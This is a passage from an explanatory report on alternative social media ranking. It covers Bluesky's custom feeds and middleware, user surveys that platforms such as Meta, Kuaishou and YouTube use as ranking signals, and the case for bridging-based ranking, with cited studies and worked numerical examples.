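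The records cover only the builder's own feed, whereas Bluesky can observe people across the whole app. Feed builders disagree about how much this matters. One told Zhou and colleagues that he now gets the same detailed data Bluesky uses for Discover, its own recommended feed. The developer of a popular feed-building tool said Discover still benefits from clicks and views that outsiders can't collect. The interviews began months before Bluesky started sharing the data, so the second comment may describe the situation before then.

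That developer would rather nobody collected the data, and worries that it will end up in personalised advertising. Bluesky can still see what readers do when they switch to a custom feed, and a third party may now see some of it too.

### How many feeds there are and who uses them

Quelle and Bovet (2024) counted 39,639 Bluesky feeds by 18,352 creators. By January 2026, Zhou and colleagues could retrieve data on 88,302 feeds by 41,955 creators. Bluesky's public records don't show who reads a feed or pins it to their home screen, so the researchers used likes of the feed itself as a substitute.

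| Likes the feed has received | Share of all feeds |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| 1 to 10 | 43% |
| 11 to 100 | 11% |
| 101 to 1,000 | 1.4% |
| More than 1,000 | 0.1% (121 feeds) |

The most popular feed had 50,757 likes, nearly 4% of the total. In 79% of feeds, nobody who had liked the feed had also liked any of its recent posts. Much of that figure comes from feeds with no likes at all. Among feeds with at least one like, it was about 62%. People who read without liking anything don't count as active on this measure.

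Because of the same gap in the records, outsiders can't count how many people leave the default feeds, but some published figures offer clues. *Serving the For You feed* (Willison, 2026) reports that about 72,000 people used that feed in April 2026, and the blog of the AT Protocol, the open protocol behind Bluesky, puts its daily users in the tens of thousands. Bluesky had over a million daily users in October 2025, so one outside feed may reach a few percent of them. Graze Social, a company that hosts feeds, says it delivered 24.5 billion posts in a year, but an app can load posts that nobody looks at.

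### What the feeds select

Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 feed creators. Of these, 23 used keywords, some along with lists of approved accounts, and 21 relied on a ready-made tool. Many described their approach as "set it and forget it". Others treated the feed as a community and spent time welcoming people and removing spam. The researchers also tried to classify the rules of all 88,302 feeds with a language model, but there were too few clues to classify most of them.

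Wang and Singhal (2026), in *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, instead examined the posts that feeds show. Between February and April 2026, they recorded the top 50 posts of 1,366 feeds about every ten minutes. Across 250 feeds, they found 64,853 sets of posts with identical text that different authors had published within two hours of each other. In a third of the sets, one copy made the top 50 and another didn't. When an author the feed had never shown before competed with one it had, the newcomer's copy ranked higher only 16% of the time. Even newcomers with more followers than their rival lost 74% of the time.

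A feed restricted to approved accounts would produce this pattern, and its readers might want it to. Wang and Singhal couldn't see the feeds' rules, so they can't tell such choices from unintended favouritism. Most of the duplicates were headlines, hashtags and greetings, which are not typical posts. Still, the result is evidence against the hope that thousands of independent feeds will automatically give newcomers a fairer chance.

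AI tools may change who can build a feed. Most creators in the interviews struggled with regular expressions, which are code for matching patterns of text, and one avoided changing a working filter for fear of breaking it. Bluesky is developing Attie, an AI tool for building feeds, but in September 2026 it was still in beta and not available from the main app. In *Programmatically Creating Bluesky Feeds on Graze.social*, an AI assistant called Muninn describes setting up a feed with 24 keywords and ten hashtags, a job its owner's system can now do in seconds. So far the tools have mainly made keyword feeds quicker to produce, and Bluesky already has tens of thousands of feeds that hardly anyone reads.

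### Whether readers are satisfied

Direct evidence on satisfaction is scarce. Zhou and colleagues didn't interview readers, and the creators they spoke to rarely heard from any.

The fullest usage data come from Paper Skygest, a feed that Greenwood and Garg launched in March 2025. It shows posts about academic papers from accounts the reader follows, newest first. Over six months it averaged 1,029 users a day, and about half of each week's users opened it on at least five days that week. Roughly half of the people who tried it more than a few times stopped using it after the first week, but the rest used it almost as much 16 weeks later. The counts may be too high, because Bluesky sometimes loads a feed before anyone asks for it.

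In the week after people first opened Paper Skygest, the share of their likes that went to posts about papers rose by 3.5 percentage points. The analysis had no comparison group, and people may have tried the feed because their interest in research was already growing. Several users publicly praised the feed unprompted, though disappointed users had less reason to post.

Connected Places, a publication about open social networks, reported on an experiment Spacecowboy ran on the For You feed. After seven days, demoting popular posts had reduced presses of "show less like this" by 8.3%, from 3,340 to 3,064, and increased feed loads by 2.4%. Likes barely changed. A few people who press the button constantly could account for much of the drop. But a single developer tested a change to a live ranking system and published the result, which large platforms seldom do.

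### Whether outsiders can do the work and pay for it

The case for middleware depends on whether outsiders can rank posts well, whether anyone will fund them, whether users will bother to choose, and whether friends' private posts can be kept from exposure. Keller supports middleware, but in 2021 she thought several of these problems were unsolved. She asked whether newcomers could process a platform's data remotely and match the platform's service.

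Third parties can run custom feeds on Bluesky, at least for a modest number of people. *Serving the For You feed* describes how Spacecowboy serves that feed from a gaming PC in a living room. Greenwood and Garg found that building a reader's list on request often took more than six seconds, so they prepare the lists in advance and deliver them in about 50 milliseconds. But Bluesky was designed for third-party feeds, and most of its posts are short texts. Ranking video for a billion people would be a much larger task.

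Keller also asked who would judge the content. Facebook employs tens of thousands of moderators, and small providers can't each hire experts in Kurdish slang or American extremist symbols. She suggested a shared database of such background information, but warned that it could spread the big platforms' judgements along with the facts. The Internet Content Rating Association tried something similar in the early 2000s, hoping that churches and charities would publish lists of sites to block or allow, but no curators came forward.

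Bluesky did attract curators, partly because the company handles deletions and moderation when it fills in a feed's list of posts. Creators can also use "labelers", independent services that tag posts as spam or AI-generated images, for example, and many feeds can share one labeler. This keeps costs down, but it makes all the feeds depend on Bluesky's moderation and on a few popular labelers, much as Keller feared.

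Funding is less secure. One tool that hosts thousands of feeds had about 150 regular donors, who covered most of its server costs until a surge of new users around the 2024 US election. Its $1,000 grant from Bluesky lasted a couple of months. Bluesky had set aside $10,000 for its first grants to developers and was no longer accepting applications in 2025. A creator who runs one of the network's largest news feeds sells advertisements, which make up about 2% of the feed's posts, and earned $2,000 to $3,000 in a year.

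Masnick had suggested subscriptions, advertising that relies on less personal data, and digital tokens that gain value as a network grows. Of the three, the interviews show that only advertising has paid a feed creator, and it gives that creator the same reason to hold people's attention that any platform has. One creator pointed out that someone could also buy a popular feed and use it to promote their own views without telling its readers. Another had turned a joke feed into one about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned.

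### Whether people will choose, and what they will choose

Under the heading "Complexity Kills", Masnick conceded that a system of protocols might be too cumbersome to attract many people. Creators on Bluesky complain that new users don't know custom feeds exist and that the app keeps recommending the same ones. One creator has sent thousands of messages to tell people about them. Even with more feeds available, users may not find a good one. Wiggins, a Bluesky user who wants design work and developer tools without politics or food, found the chronological feed stale and the Discover feed too random. The For You feed was better but relied too heavily on accounts Wiggins followed.

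While Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper, For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. They take this as a sign that people recreate the personalised feeds they left behind. But many people may have objected only to who controlled the personalised ranking. For You's ranking rule is public and people can experiment with it, although it still learns from likes.

People who do choose a feed may pick one that only flatters their side. Several critics of the Stanford plan argued that middleware would not stem toxic content and might even intensify it. Masnick acknowledged the concern that people would pick a filter from their own political party, but he expected the effect to be limited because popular filters would exclude conspiracy theorists, who would then reach only people who sought them out. Those people might still see nothing that contradicts their beliefs, even if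 everyone else was protected. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, ranking by users' own answers mostly removed tweets from political opponents, so the worry has some basis.

Keller defends middleware on legal grounds. The US Constitution prevents lawmakers from ordering platforms to remove much false or harmful speech, and from forcing them to carry particular messages. Critics therefore have to compare middleware with alternatives the law allows, which excludes many they might prefer.

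### Friends' posts and the law

A user can let a middleware company read their own data, but their feed consists of other people's posts. Keller gives the example of a cousin who shares breastfeeding pictures with a limited list of friends. Fukuyama answers that middleware should not have access to private posts. That protects the cousin but leaves the provider with little to rank on Facebook, where the average user in one dataset had 328 friends, only 54 of whom had public statuses. If providers asked every friend for consent, people would constantly get requests from companies they have never heard of. Bluesky avoids the problem because its feeds use public posts, so its success doesn't show that middleware could work on a network of private ones.

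Platforms have also used the law to keep outsiders from accessing their data. Facebook pursued Power Ventures, which combined feeds from several networks, in court until the company went out of business. In 2020 Facebook threatened to block a New York University tool that collected political advertisements from volunteers' accounts, because the tool could also see their friends' posts. Keller thinks lawmakers could easily amend the hacking laws behind such cases, but sees no easy answer on privacy, since users can expose their friends' data as well as their own. This happened in the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018, when Facebook users had given an outside company access to their friends' data.

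Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in March 2025 with a start date of July 2026, requires social media companies to let users transfer their data, including their connections, to other services through open protocols. This makes it easier to leave for a rival network, rather than letting a third party rank the feed on the original one.

Ethan Zuckerman, a public policy scholar at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, went to court instead. In *Zuckerman v. Meta*, filed in May 2024, he asked a federal judge to declare that he could lawfully release a browser extension for unfollowing everyone on Facebook at once, which would empty the feed. Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts, also protects makers of filtering tools, and he argued that this protection covered his extension. In November 2024 the judge dismissed the case as premature because he had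 not yet built the extension. The ruling left him free to file again and did not decide whether the law protects such tools.

### Feeds that people can copy or govern together

In October 2026, a group made up mostly of neuroscientists at Columbia University proposed "forkable" recommenders, which users could copy and modify (Cheng, Farzmahdi and colleagues, *Improving social media for democratic discourse*). People would choose from a marketplace of audited, open-source ranking systems and compare the resulting feeds side by side. The group acknowledges that few people will switch without a clear benefit, and suggests offering ready-made options. It also acknowledges that outside algorithms could leak data, and suggests audits and restricted access to data. The For You playground already lets people adjust a feed and see the results, though without an audit.

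In communal curation, a group would agree on its values and publish a feed that anyone could follow. Unlike a Facebook group, the feed could include posts by people outside the group. An earlier system, *Cura* (2023), uses members' votes to predict which posts a community's chosen curators would approve, so the curators don't have to read everything. Changing the curators produced recognisable changes in the feed, and the evaluation suggested that curation could halve antisocial behaviour without extra moderation.

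Cheng and colleagues also propose a daily ballot. Users in a region would vote on priorities, and the platform would adjust everyone's feed for the next 24 hours, for example by showing 30% more local news and 20% fewer viral posts. The main risks they list are low turnout and manipulated votes. A ballot also applies the majority's wishes to people who voted the other way or didn't vote, whereas someone who dislikes a communal feed can stop following it.

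Their most ambitious idea is the stream network, in which each person's feed blends other people's feeds. A post's priority could be a weighted average of its priorities in the feeds it came from. If a reader gives a friend's feed a weight of 0.75 and a newspaper's 0.25, a post with a priority of 0.8 in the friend's feed and 0.2 in the newspaper's gets 0.65. The reader sets the weights, but the friend's feed may itself blend a dozen others, so the reader may not know whose judgement put a post at the top.

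## Turning survey answers into a ranking signal

Buttons, written requests and custom feeds only help people who use them, and most users never do. With a survey, the platform chooses whom to ask and when, and asks one question about one post. This reaches people who would never open a settings menu, but it yields very little data. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, attaches a question to about 0.5% of video views, and that users respond to fewer than 2% of those questions. That is at most one answer for every 10,000 views, so someone who watched 200 videos a day would answer about once every 50 days.

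Asking more often is not an easy solution, because each question interrupts the viewer. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender that academics run for research. Its weekly surveys drew very few responses, although the team tried to keep them short.

Platforms have only a few thousand survey answers a day to help rank billions of posts. They survey a random sample of users and correct for some kinds of people being more likely to answer than others. They then train a model to predict how any user would answer a survey about any post, and use the prediction to adjust the post's score.

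### Asking at random

A small share of users produces most of the engagement on a platform, and some people use controls much more than others. People also report or block posts to help their own account or cause. A random survey avoids both problems because the platform decides whom to ask. It can also clarify what a like means. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys may care about the awards, the artist or the dress.

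Platforms differ in when they show survey questions. Kuaishou waits until a person has watched seven seconds of a video or half of it, so that people have seen some of the video before they answer. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) at Meta placed questions at random points in a video feed, including after videos that people had skipped. Their approach collects opinions on videos people reject at a glance, which Kuaishou's doesn't cover.

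The wording of a survey question matters as much as its timing. Staff from several platforms told the 2024 workshop that "Does this post make you angry?" gets different answers from a question about whether it would make other people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" set a low bar and did little to separate posts that were somewhat worth the time from those that were very much worth it. YouTube once addressed this by offering mostly superlatives as answer options, which ranged from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

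YouTube was using surveys well before most of this research appeared. A spokeswoman said it had changed its algorithm in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", according to Fortune (2019). In a 2021 account of its recommender, YouTube explained that it asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars and give their reasons. It counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as what it calls valued watch time. If someone spends 40 minutes on a video they rate two stars and ten minutes on one they rate five, their watch time is 50 minutes and their valued watch time is ten.

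### Correcting for who answers

Choosing people at random does not make the answers representative, because people can ignore the question. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *USM* that some TikTok users were far more willing to respond than others. To correct for this, they trained a second model to predict each person's chance of answering, then weighted each answer by one divided by that chance.

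Suppose, for example, that TikTok asks 1,000 people whether they liked a video, and half of them belong to a group that rarely answers surveys.

| Group | People asked | Chance of answering | Answers | "I like it" | Weight per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing | 500 | 10% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Reluctant | 500 | 2% | 10 | 4 | 50 |

Of the 60 answers, 44 (73%) are favourable. After weighting, the willing group contributes 400 likes and the reluctant group 200, so the estimate for all 1,000 people is 60%. Each reluctant person who answers now stands for 50 people, which makes the estimate less biased but also less stable, since one careless tap counts 50 times. Bakhshi and colleagues trimmed the most extreme weights for a similar reason. Their correction covered age, region, time on the platform and activity level, and left differences of less than 0.1 standard deviations on every trait.

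Yu and colleagues tested how often their model gave a higher dislike score to a video someone had disliked than to one they hadn't. The correction raised this from 74% to 77% overall, and from 71% to 86% for the quarter of responses from the people least likely to answer. The correction should help most in that quarter, but the researchers published no margins of error. After they added components that adjust the model's calculations to details such as the user's language, region and device, the correction improved overall accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

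Weighting works only if the people who answer resemble the people in their group who don't. If some users respond only when a video annoys them, and their records don't show this, the weights will amplify their complaints. Weighting also can't fix answers that people give at random, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge is still a problem.

### Predicting the answers nobody gave

A few thousand survey answers are far too few to train a large ranking model from scratch. But the platform already predicts whether a user will finish a video, like it or hide it, so Meta trains a small model that takes those predictions as inputs, along with some new facts about the user and the video. The small model only has to learn how the predictions relate to the survey answers.

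Bakhshi and colleagues do this with logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. They count "likely" and "very likely" as a yes and the two "unlikely" options as a no, and leave out neutral answers because including them made the predictions worse.

This works much like the value formula, except that the survey answers, rather than the platform, determine the weights. If people who are likely to reply to a video also tend to rate it badly, the model will learn a negative weight for replies.

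Bakhshi and colleagues report that each kind of engagement, taken alone, revealed little about how people would answer survey questions, and they give this as a reason to run surveys. It is also a reason to expect modest results from a model that relies heavily on engagement to predict the answers. Such a model will make the same prediction for two videos with the same inputs, even if users are glad they watched one and regret watching the other.

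One platform at the 2024 workshop said the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers was about 0.2. If both follow a bell curve, a model that accurate would pick the post a user prefers from a random pair about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That small edge can still be useful when the platform applies it to every post in a feed. Others warned that a single model may work well for posts about cats and badly for posts about politics, so a platform may need extra answers on some subjects. The workshop's paper doesn't identify the platforms behind these reports, but its ten authors included two people from Pinterest and two from LinkedIn. YouTube checks its own model by comparing its predictions with answers held back from training.

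Kuaishou builds the answers into its main ranker instead of adding a model on top. Because behavioural data would otherwise swamp the answers, Li and colleagues train a small side network on them alone. The ranker can use information from the side network, but training the ranker on watch time and likes cannot alter that network. Training also pushes the ranker to place videos that users called satisfying further ahead of those they called unsatisfying. Li and colleagues adapted this step from direct preference optimisation, a method for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse replies. New answers can therefore affect the ranking almost as they arrive.

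### Facebook's interest survey

Meta's best-documented survey asks Facebook users to answer, on a scale from 1 to 5, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The company had previously inferred interests using rules about past engagement, and it used the answers to check how well those rules worked.

| Test on stored answers | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Videos identified as a match that users said were a match (precision) | 48.3% | 63.2% |
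| Matching videos that the method found (recall) | 45.4% | 66.1% |
| All videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |

When the old rules identified a video as a true interest, they were wrong slightly more than half the time. The survey model is clearly better, but more than a third of its picks are still wrong.

Meta adds the model's prediction to the final value formula, where it gives some videos a modest boost and demotes others. The company also uses the prediction earlier, to update its estimate of each user's interests and to find more candidate videos. The rest of the formula is unchanged. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, the Video tab still orders videos by how likely users are to engage with them.

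In A/B tests on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%. The feeds contained more niche videos and fewer that were merely popular. Meta doesn't publish the starting levels, but if half of all ratings had been high before the change, a relative rise of 5.4% would have brought the share to 52.7%.

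That is a real improvement in what people say about their feeds, and the rise in engagement suggests that Meta did not have to sacrifice engagement to get it. Meta does not report how long the tests ran or give margins of error. The ratings also presumably come from the same survey question that the model learned to predict. If so, higher ratings show that the model found videos closer to people's interests, but not that people were glad they watched them, since a video can match someone's interests and still waste their time.

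### Three questions and next-day return

Bakhshi and colleagues compared the interest question with two others. They ran the surveys separately on a large video feed in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025:

- **Interest match:** the same question about interests, with 58,872 answers.
- **Worth your time:** "Was this video worth your time?", with 76,263 answers.
- **Retentive relevance:** how likely the person was to return to the platform "to view more posts like this", with 63,708 answers.

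The researchers then tried to predict who would return the next day, counting people as returning if they watched more than a minimal number of recommended videos. The starting model already used extensive data on each user, including 28 days of past engagement and their activity that day. The researchers added one survey answer at a time to this model.

| Information in the model | Correct, all users | Correct, users with little history |
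|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus the return question | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Plus interest match | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the return question made a significant difference. A gain of five percentage points from one answer about one video is large, given how much information the model already had.

The researchers built a model to predict answers to that question and used it to adjust the ranking:

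new score = ordinary score + boost − demotion

A video gets a fixed boost, α, if the predicted probability p that the user would give it a positive answer is above 0.76. If p is below 0.38, the video gets a demotion of β × (0.38 − p), which grows as p falls. Videos in between keep their ordinary score. Bakhshi and colleagues don't publish α or β, so the example below uses α = 0.05 and β = 0.5.

| Video | Ordinary score | Predicted probability (p) | Adjustment | New score |
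|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.5 × (0.38 − 0.20) = −0.09 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.43 | 0.80 | +0.05 | 0.48 |

The adjustment reverses the order, from A, B, C to C, B, A. With these settings, a video at 0.77 would get the full boost and one at 0.75 would get none, while one at 0.37 would lose only 0.005. The researchers set the upper threshold so that 80% of the videos above it would actually get a positive answer, but the lower one so that only 60% of those below it would get a negative one. About four in ten demotions are therefore undeserved, and the gentler slope at the bottom suits this weaker evidence.

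In a 14-day A/B test, visits per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, that is about one extra visit a year. The like rate rose by 0.169% and skips fell by 0.188%. Complaints fell more, with reported content down 1.36% and "Not interested" feedback down 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues label these figures both as percentage changes and as percentage points, but only the first makes sense for visits. The drop in complaints is better evidence that people liked what they saw than the rise in visits is. The published results include no survey answers from the test, so they don't show whether people found their time better spent.

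### Survey answers and retention

In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention. Three companies have since published some.

| Company | Length of test | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok | "Long-term", no figure given | Retention | +0.01% |
| Kuaishou | 7 days | Retention over seven days | +0.04% |
| Meta (return question) | 14 days | Visits per user | +0.03% |

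The effects are tiny but all in the same direction, and on a service with a billion users even 0.03% is a lot of visits. TikTok's figure measures an improvement to an existing survey model, so the full effect of using one may be larger. Kuaishou changed the structure of its ranker when it added the survey answers, so the surveys' own contribution is uncertain. All three sets of results come from company staff, and companies have little reason to publish survey models that failed.

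Stated satisfaction improved along with use. On one part of Kuaishou's service, "satisfied" answers rose by 0.93%, "dissatisfied" ones fell by 0.65% and watch time rose by 0.56%. After TikTok launched its model, which also covers a survey about inappropriate videos, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These results show no sign that people abandon a feed because it takes account of their answers. But the companies made only small corrections to feeds that still rank mostly by behaviour, and small corrections are the least likely to harm a platform.

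### Whether a question chosen for retention still measures value

The comparison of the three questions gives a platform a commercial reason to keep only the one about returning. Unsurprisingly, that question predicts whether people return, but it is less clear whether it also measures what they value.

Someone who finishes every short video and regrets how they spent the evening might say the last clip was "barely" worth their time. But if the app asked how likely they were to come back for more like it, they could truthfully answer "very likely", because they know their own habits. A ranking based on that second question would then boost the clips they regret watching.

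Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about whether a video was worth the time. The correlation was higher for subjects such as learning and do-it-yourself (0.69) and lower for celebrities, technology and fashion (0.51). The choice of question therefore matters most for videos people watch out of interest rather than for practical benefit.

Platforms also choose survey questions with results besides retention in mind. Several told the workshop that they had tried different wordings until they found one that matched their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can use an innocuous question in this way to justify a more controversial decision. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked its measures of misinformation. When a company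 uses a survey to support a decision it has already made, the survey is a poor guide to what users would have asked for, even if the decision is a good one.

There is a serious case for trusting retention over survey answers. Answering a survey takes almost no effort, and people may give the answer that sounds best, whereas coming back takes time they could have spent on something else. Someone who has used a service for years knows what it offers and keeps choosing it. On this view, one survey answer isn't enough to conclude that they don't value it. *SaFRO* (2026), on short-video search, calls long-term retention "more indicative of genuine satisfaction" than clicks, though noisy and slow to appear. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) similarly gives more weight to short-term actions that have been associated with good long-term outcomes, and calls these weights "long-term satisfaction proxies".

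The reply is strongest when people who could easily leave keep using the app for years. The evidence for the return question covers only the next day and a 14-day test, which is too short to distinguish a habit from a considered choice. In their 2025 preprint, Bakhshi and colleagues presented the question as a way to capture "long-term user satisfaction". In the published version, they claim only that it predicts short-run return, and they acknowledge that the results don't establish longer-run value. Even lasting use shows only that people get more from the app than from the alternatives they consider. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users keep returning to a feed that has lost most of its benefit.

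Some of the industry's vocabulary blurs the difference between engagement and satisfaction. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) tests a change to two short-video rankers, one of them Kuaishou's survey-based system, and lists retention, watch time and likes as "user satisfaction metrics". A team that defines satisfaction this way cannot tell when people are watching more but enjoying it less.

Asking whether a post was "worth your time" can be useful for ranking even though the answers don't predict the next day's visits. When Facebook used predicted answers to this question to rank political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. The answers may not predict visits because something can be worth a person's time without giving them a reason to come back tomorrow, such as a video on how to fix a dripping tap. They may also bunch too closely at the top of the scale to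 predict much.

The interest question is a more direct counterexample. It did not significantly improve predictions of next-day return, yet Meta says that ranking by predicted answers to it improved retention. These results can both be true because one person's opinion of one video is little help in predicting whether they will open the app tomorrow, but a model trained on many such opinions affects every video they see. A platform that rejects questions because they don't improve predictions of return may therefore discard some that would have helped, even by its own commercial standard.

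Retention was a goal of the interest survey too. Its designers, Lv, Hogg and colleagues, wrote in an abstract for ACM RecSys' *Wednesday Poster Session* that they wanted users to feel "this app knows me!" and so keep coming back. But their question is about the video, not future visits, so its meaning doesn't depend on that goal. A platform could choose questions by what they mean and use retention only to check that a change isn't driving people away.

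### What a question about one video leaves out

Asking about single videos misses problems that build up over a session. A viewer may find each 30-second clip worthwhile but not the two hours spent watching them. YouTube has asked viewers about their homepage as a whole, with options such as too many clickbait videos or too few new topics. Viewers have also said in surveys that they see the same recommendation too often, and PPC Land reports that YouTube has tested a limit of eight showings per video. People sometimes click on a later showing, so engagement data alone would make the repetition look worthwhile.

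Broader questions are harder to use in ranking. Facebook's 2018 shift towards "meaningful social interactions", one of its largest ranking changes, increased the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction by only 0.5%. Workshop participants suggested asking about the last session as a compromise, since the answers cover more than one post but respond to changes more readily than answers about life in general.

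Other things also matter about a post besides satisfaction. YouTube gives the example of viewers who are very satisfied with videos claiming the Earth is flat. It doesn't want to recommend such videos however well they score, so on news and science it lets ratings by human evaluators overrule the surveys. Those evaluators follow public guidelines, but the company wrote them, and viewers who disagree have no say in them.

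## What bridging-based ranking is and the case for making it the default

Buttons, custom feeds and surveys are all ways of finding out whether a post suits the person who sees it. Bridging-based ranking also considers how people who usually disagree with one another respond to the post. Ovadya (2022), in *Bridging-Based Ranking*, defined it as ranking that rewards content for leading to "positive interactions across diverse audiences, even when the topic may be divisive". In his example, Twitter might show someone either of two articles about immigration. Engagement ranking would pick the one more likely to keep them on the app, perhaps because it left them ranting, while bridging would favour the one that helps the opposing sides understand each other.

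Ovadya and Luke Thorburn, a researcher at King's College London, developed the idea in *Bridging Systems* (2023). They extended it to anything that directs people's attention, including the human facilitator of a meeting, and described the goal more fully as increasing understanding and trust between opposed groups so that they can argue, deliberate or cooperate productively. No platform can observe such changes while it ranks a post, so the usual substitute is diverse approval, meaning approval from people who would normally disagree. This substitute is imperfect because a puppy video may win approval from everyone without helping anyone understand their opponents.

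Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, describe a simple way to calculate diverse approval, which scores an item by its lowest approval rate in any group. Other systems multiply the groups' rates together. Suppose a platform has 70 Green users and 30 Blue ones:

| Post | Greens who approve | Blues who approve | All users who approve | Lowest group rate | Product of the rates |
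|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 66% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| C | 80% | 40% | 68% | 0.40 | 0.32 |

Post A comes a close second on total approval but last on both bridging scores, because nearly all its support comes from Greens. Multiplication ranks C first, because its popularity with Greens makes up for weaker support among Blues, but the lowest-rate rule ranks B first.

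Polis is an open-source tool for public consultations that Taiwan's government has used to help make policy. Participants vote on one another's short statements, and the software groups people who vote alike. It then multiplies the groups' levels of support for each statement to highlight those that all the groups tend to support. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) applied bridging to statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. Bridging is easier in both settings than in a social feed, because everyone is discussing the same questions and a vote is a clearer sign of agreement than a like.

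### What bridging is not

Post A shows the difference between bridging and majority approval. X's Community Notes feature, originally called Birdwatch, lets users write and rate notes that add context to posts. It switched from a majority rule to bridging in 2022. *Birdwatch* (2022) reports surveys in which people across the political spectrum found notes chosen by bridging more helpful than those chosen by a non-bridging method.

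Bridging also differs from political centrism. A call to ban members of Congress from trading shares might appeal to both left and right without being a moderate position. A compromise on abortion could be halfway between the parties' positions and please neither.

A feed that alternates between left-wing and right-wing outlets has diverse sources, but it won't bridge divides if each article insults the other side. Ovadya warns against pushing opponents' content at people to change them, citing evidence that this can increase polarization.

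Civility is a matter of tone, so a civil post isn't necessarily a bridging one. A courteous essay arguing that the other party's supporters shouldn't be allowed to vote would hardly bridge political divides, but people across the political spectrum might agree with a foul-mouthed complaint about airline fees. Software that detects incivility also makes mistakes. Revel and colleagues cite studies in which it disproportionately flagged comments written in African-American English and comments about encounters with racism.

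Bridging does not measure truth. Supporters of the losing candidate may reject an accurate statement about who won a disputed election, and both sides may approve of a flattering myth about their country's past. *Community Notes* (2025), which compares the feature across languages, reports the criticism that bridging may neglect contentious claims that are verifiably true or false.

### Three ways to build it

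A platform can measure the approval a post receives from people who usually disagree. Nieman Lab's *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (2023) reports that Facebook tested this on comments. Leaked company documents showed that comments with positive engagement from diverse audiences were higher quality and "much less likely" to draw reports for bullying, hate or inciting violence. The method doesn't require software that can interpret the text. Ovadya considers this important because recommenders often do the most harm in places where software handles the local languages poorly.

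But approval data takes time to collect, and a feed may never collect it from both sides if it shows a post to only one. Likes can also be a poor measure of approval. Even with accurate approval data, bridging can favour the wrong posts, as Revel and colleagues illustrate with fans of two basketball teams, the Celtics and the Knicks. If the only posts both sets of fans like are about Kadeem Allen, who played for both teams, bridging could fill the feed with posts about him at the expense of what most fans came for.

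If a ranker predicts each side's approval, it doesn't have to wait for people to give it. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative rankings. One used a language model to predict whether the average Republican and the average Democrat would both find a political post "valuable, interesting, and engaging". The score therefore depends on how the model represents the average partisan, which may be a caricature or out of date. It also ignores disagreements within each party.

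The remaining method scores features of the text that its designers think help to bridge divides. Two of the other rankings in the experiment used Perspective API, a text-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, to promote posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. This avoids sorting people into groups, but the score does not measure whether people on either side approve of a post. A compassionate post about one side's victims can deepen resentment of the other side, and a dry announcement that both sides welcome may score badly.

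### The argument for a bridging default

Ovadya wants platforms to adopt bridging as their default. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Ranking rewards some kinds of behaviour with attention.
2. Engagement ranking rewards division.
3. No ranking is neutral, so a platform cannot avoid choosing what to reward.
4. Rewarding approval across groups would change what people post.
5. Bridging is therefore a better default than engagement or chronological ranking.

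The claim that ranking rewards behaviour is hard to dispute. People can turn attention into money, power and status, so they produce what gets attention. Ovadya points out that YouTube's switch to counting watch time encouraged creators to make longer videos. But politicians and journalists also answer to voters, donors and editors, so a new ranking would change only some of their incentives.

There is good evidence that engagement ranking rewards divisive political posts. Milli and colleagues found this on Twitter. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) demonstrates a mechanism in experiments with hard news. People with more extreme views engage more, which pushes the items they favour up the ranking, where people with less extreme views then interact with them too.

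It is less certain that this makes whole societies more divided. Stray (2021) concluded in *Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* that social media algorithms did not seem to be a primary driver of country-level polarization, though they could be a useful place to intervene. Turning off ranking on Facebook and Instagram for three months also had no significant effect on affective polarization. Ovadya acknowledges that academics disagree on the question. Bridging could still help if the algorithms didn't cause the problem, but the case for it would be less urgent. Ovadya's warning of a "division threshold" beyond which democracy can no longer function is speculative.

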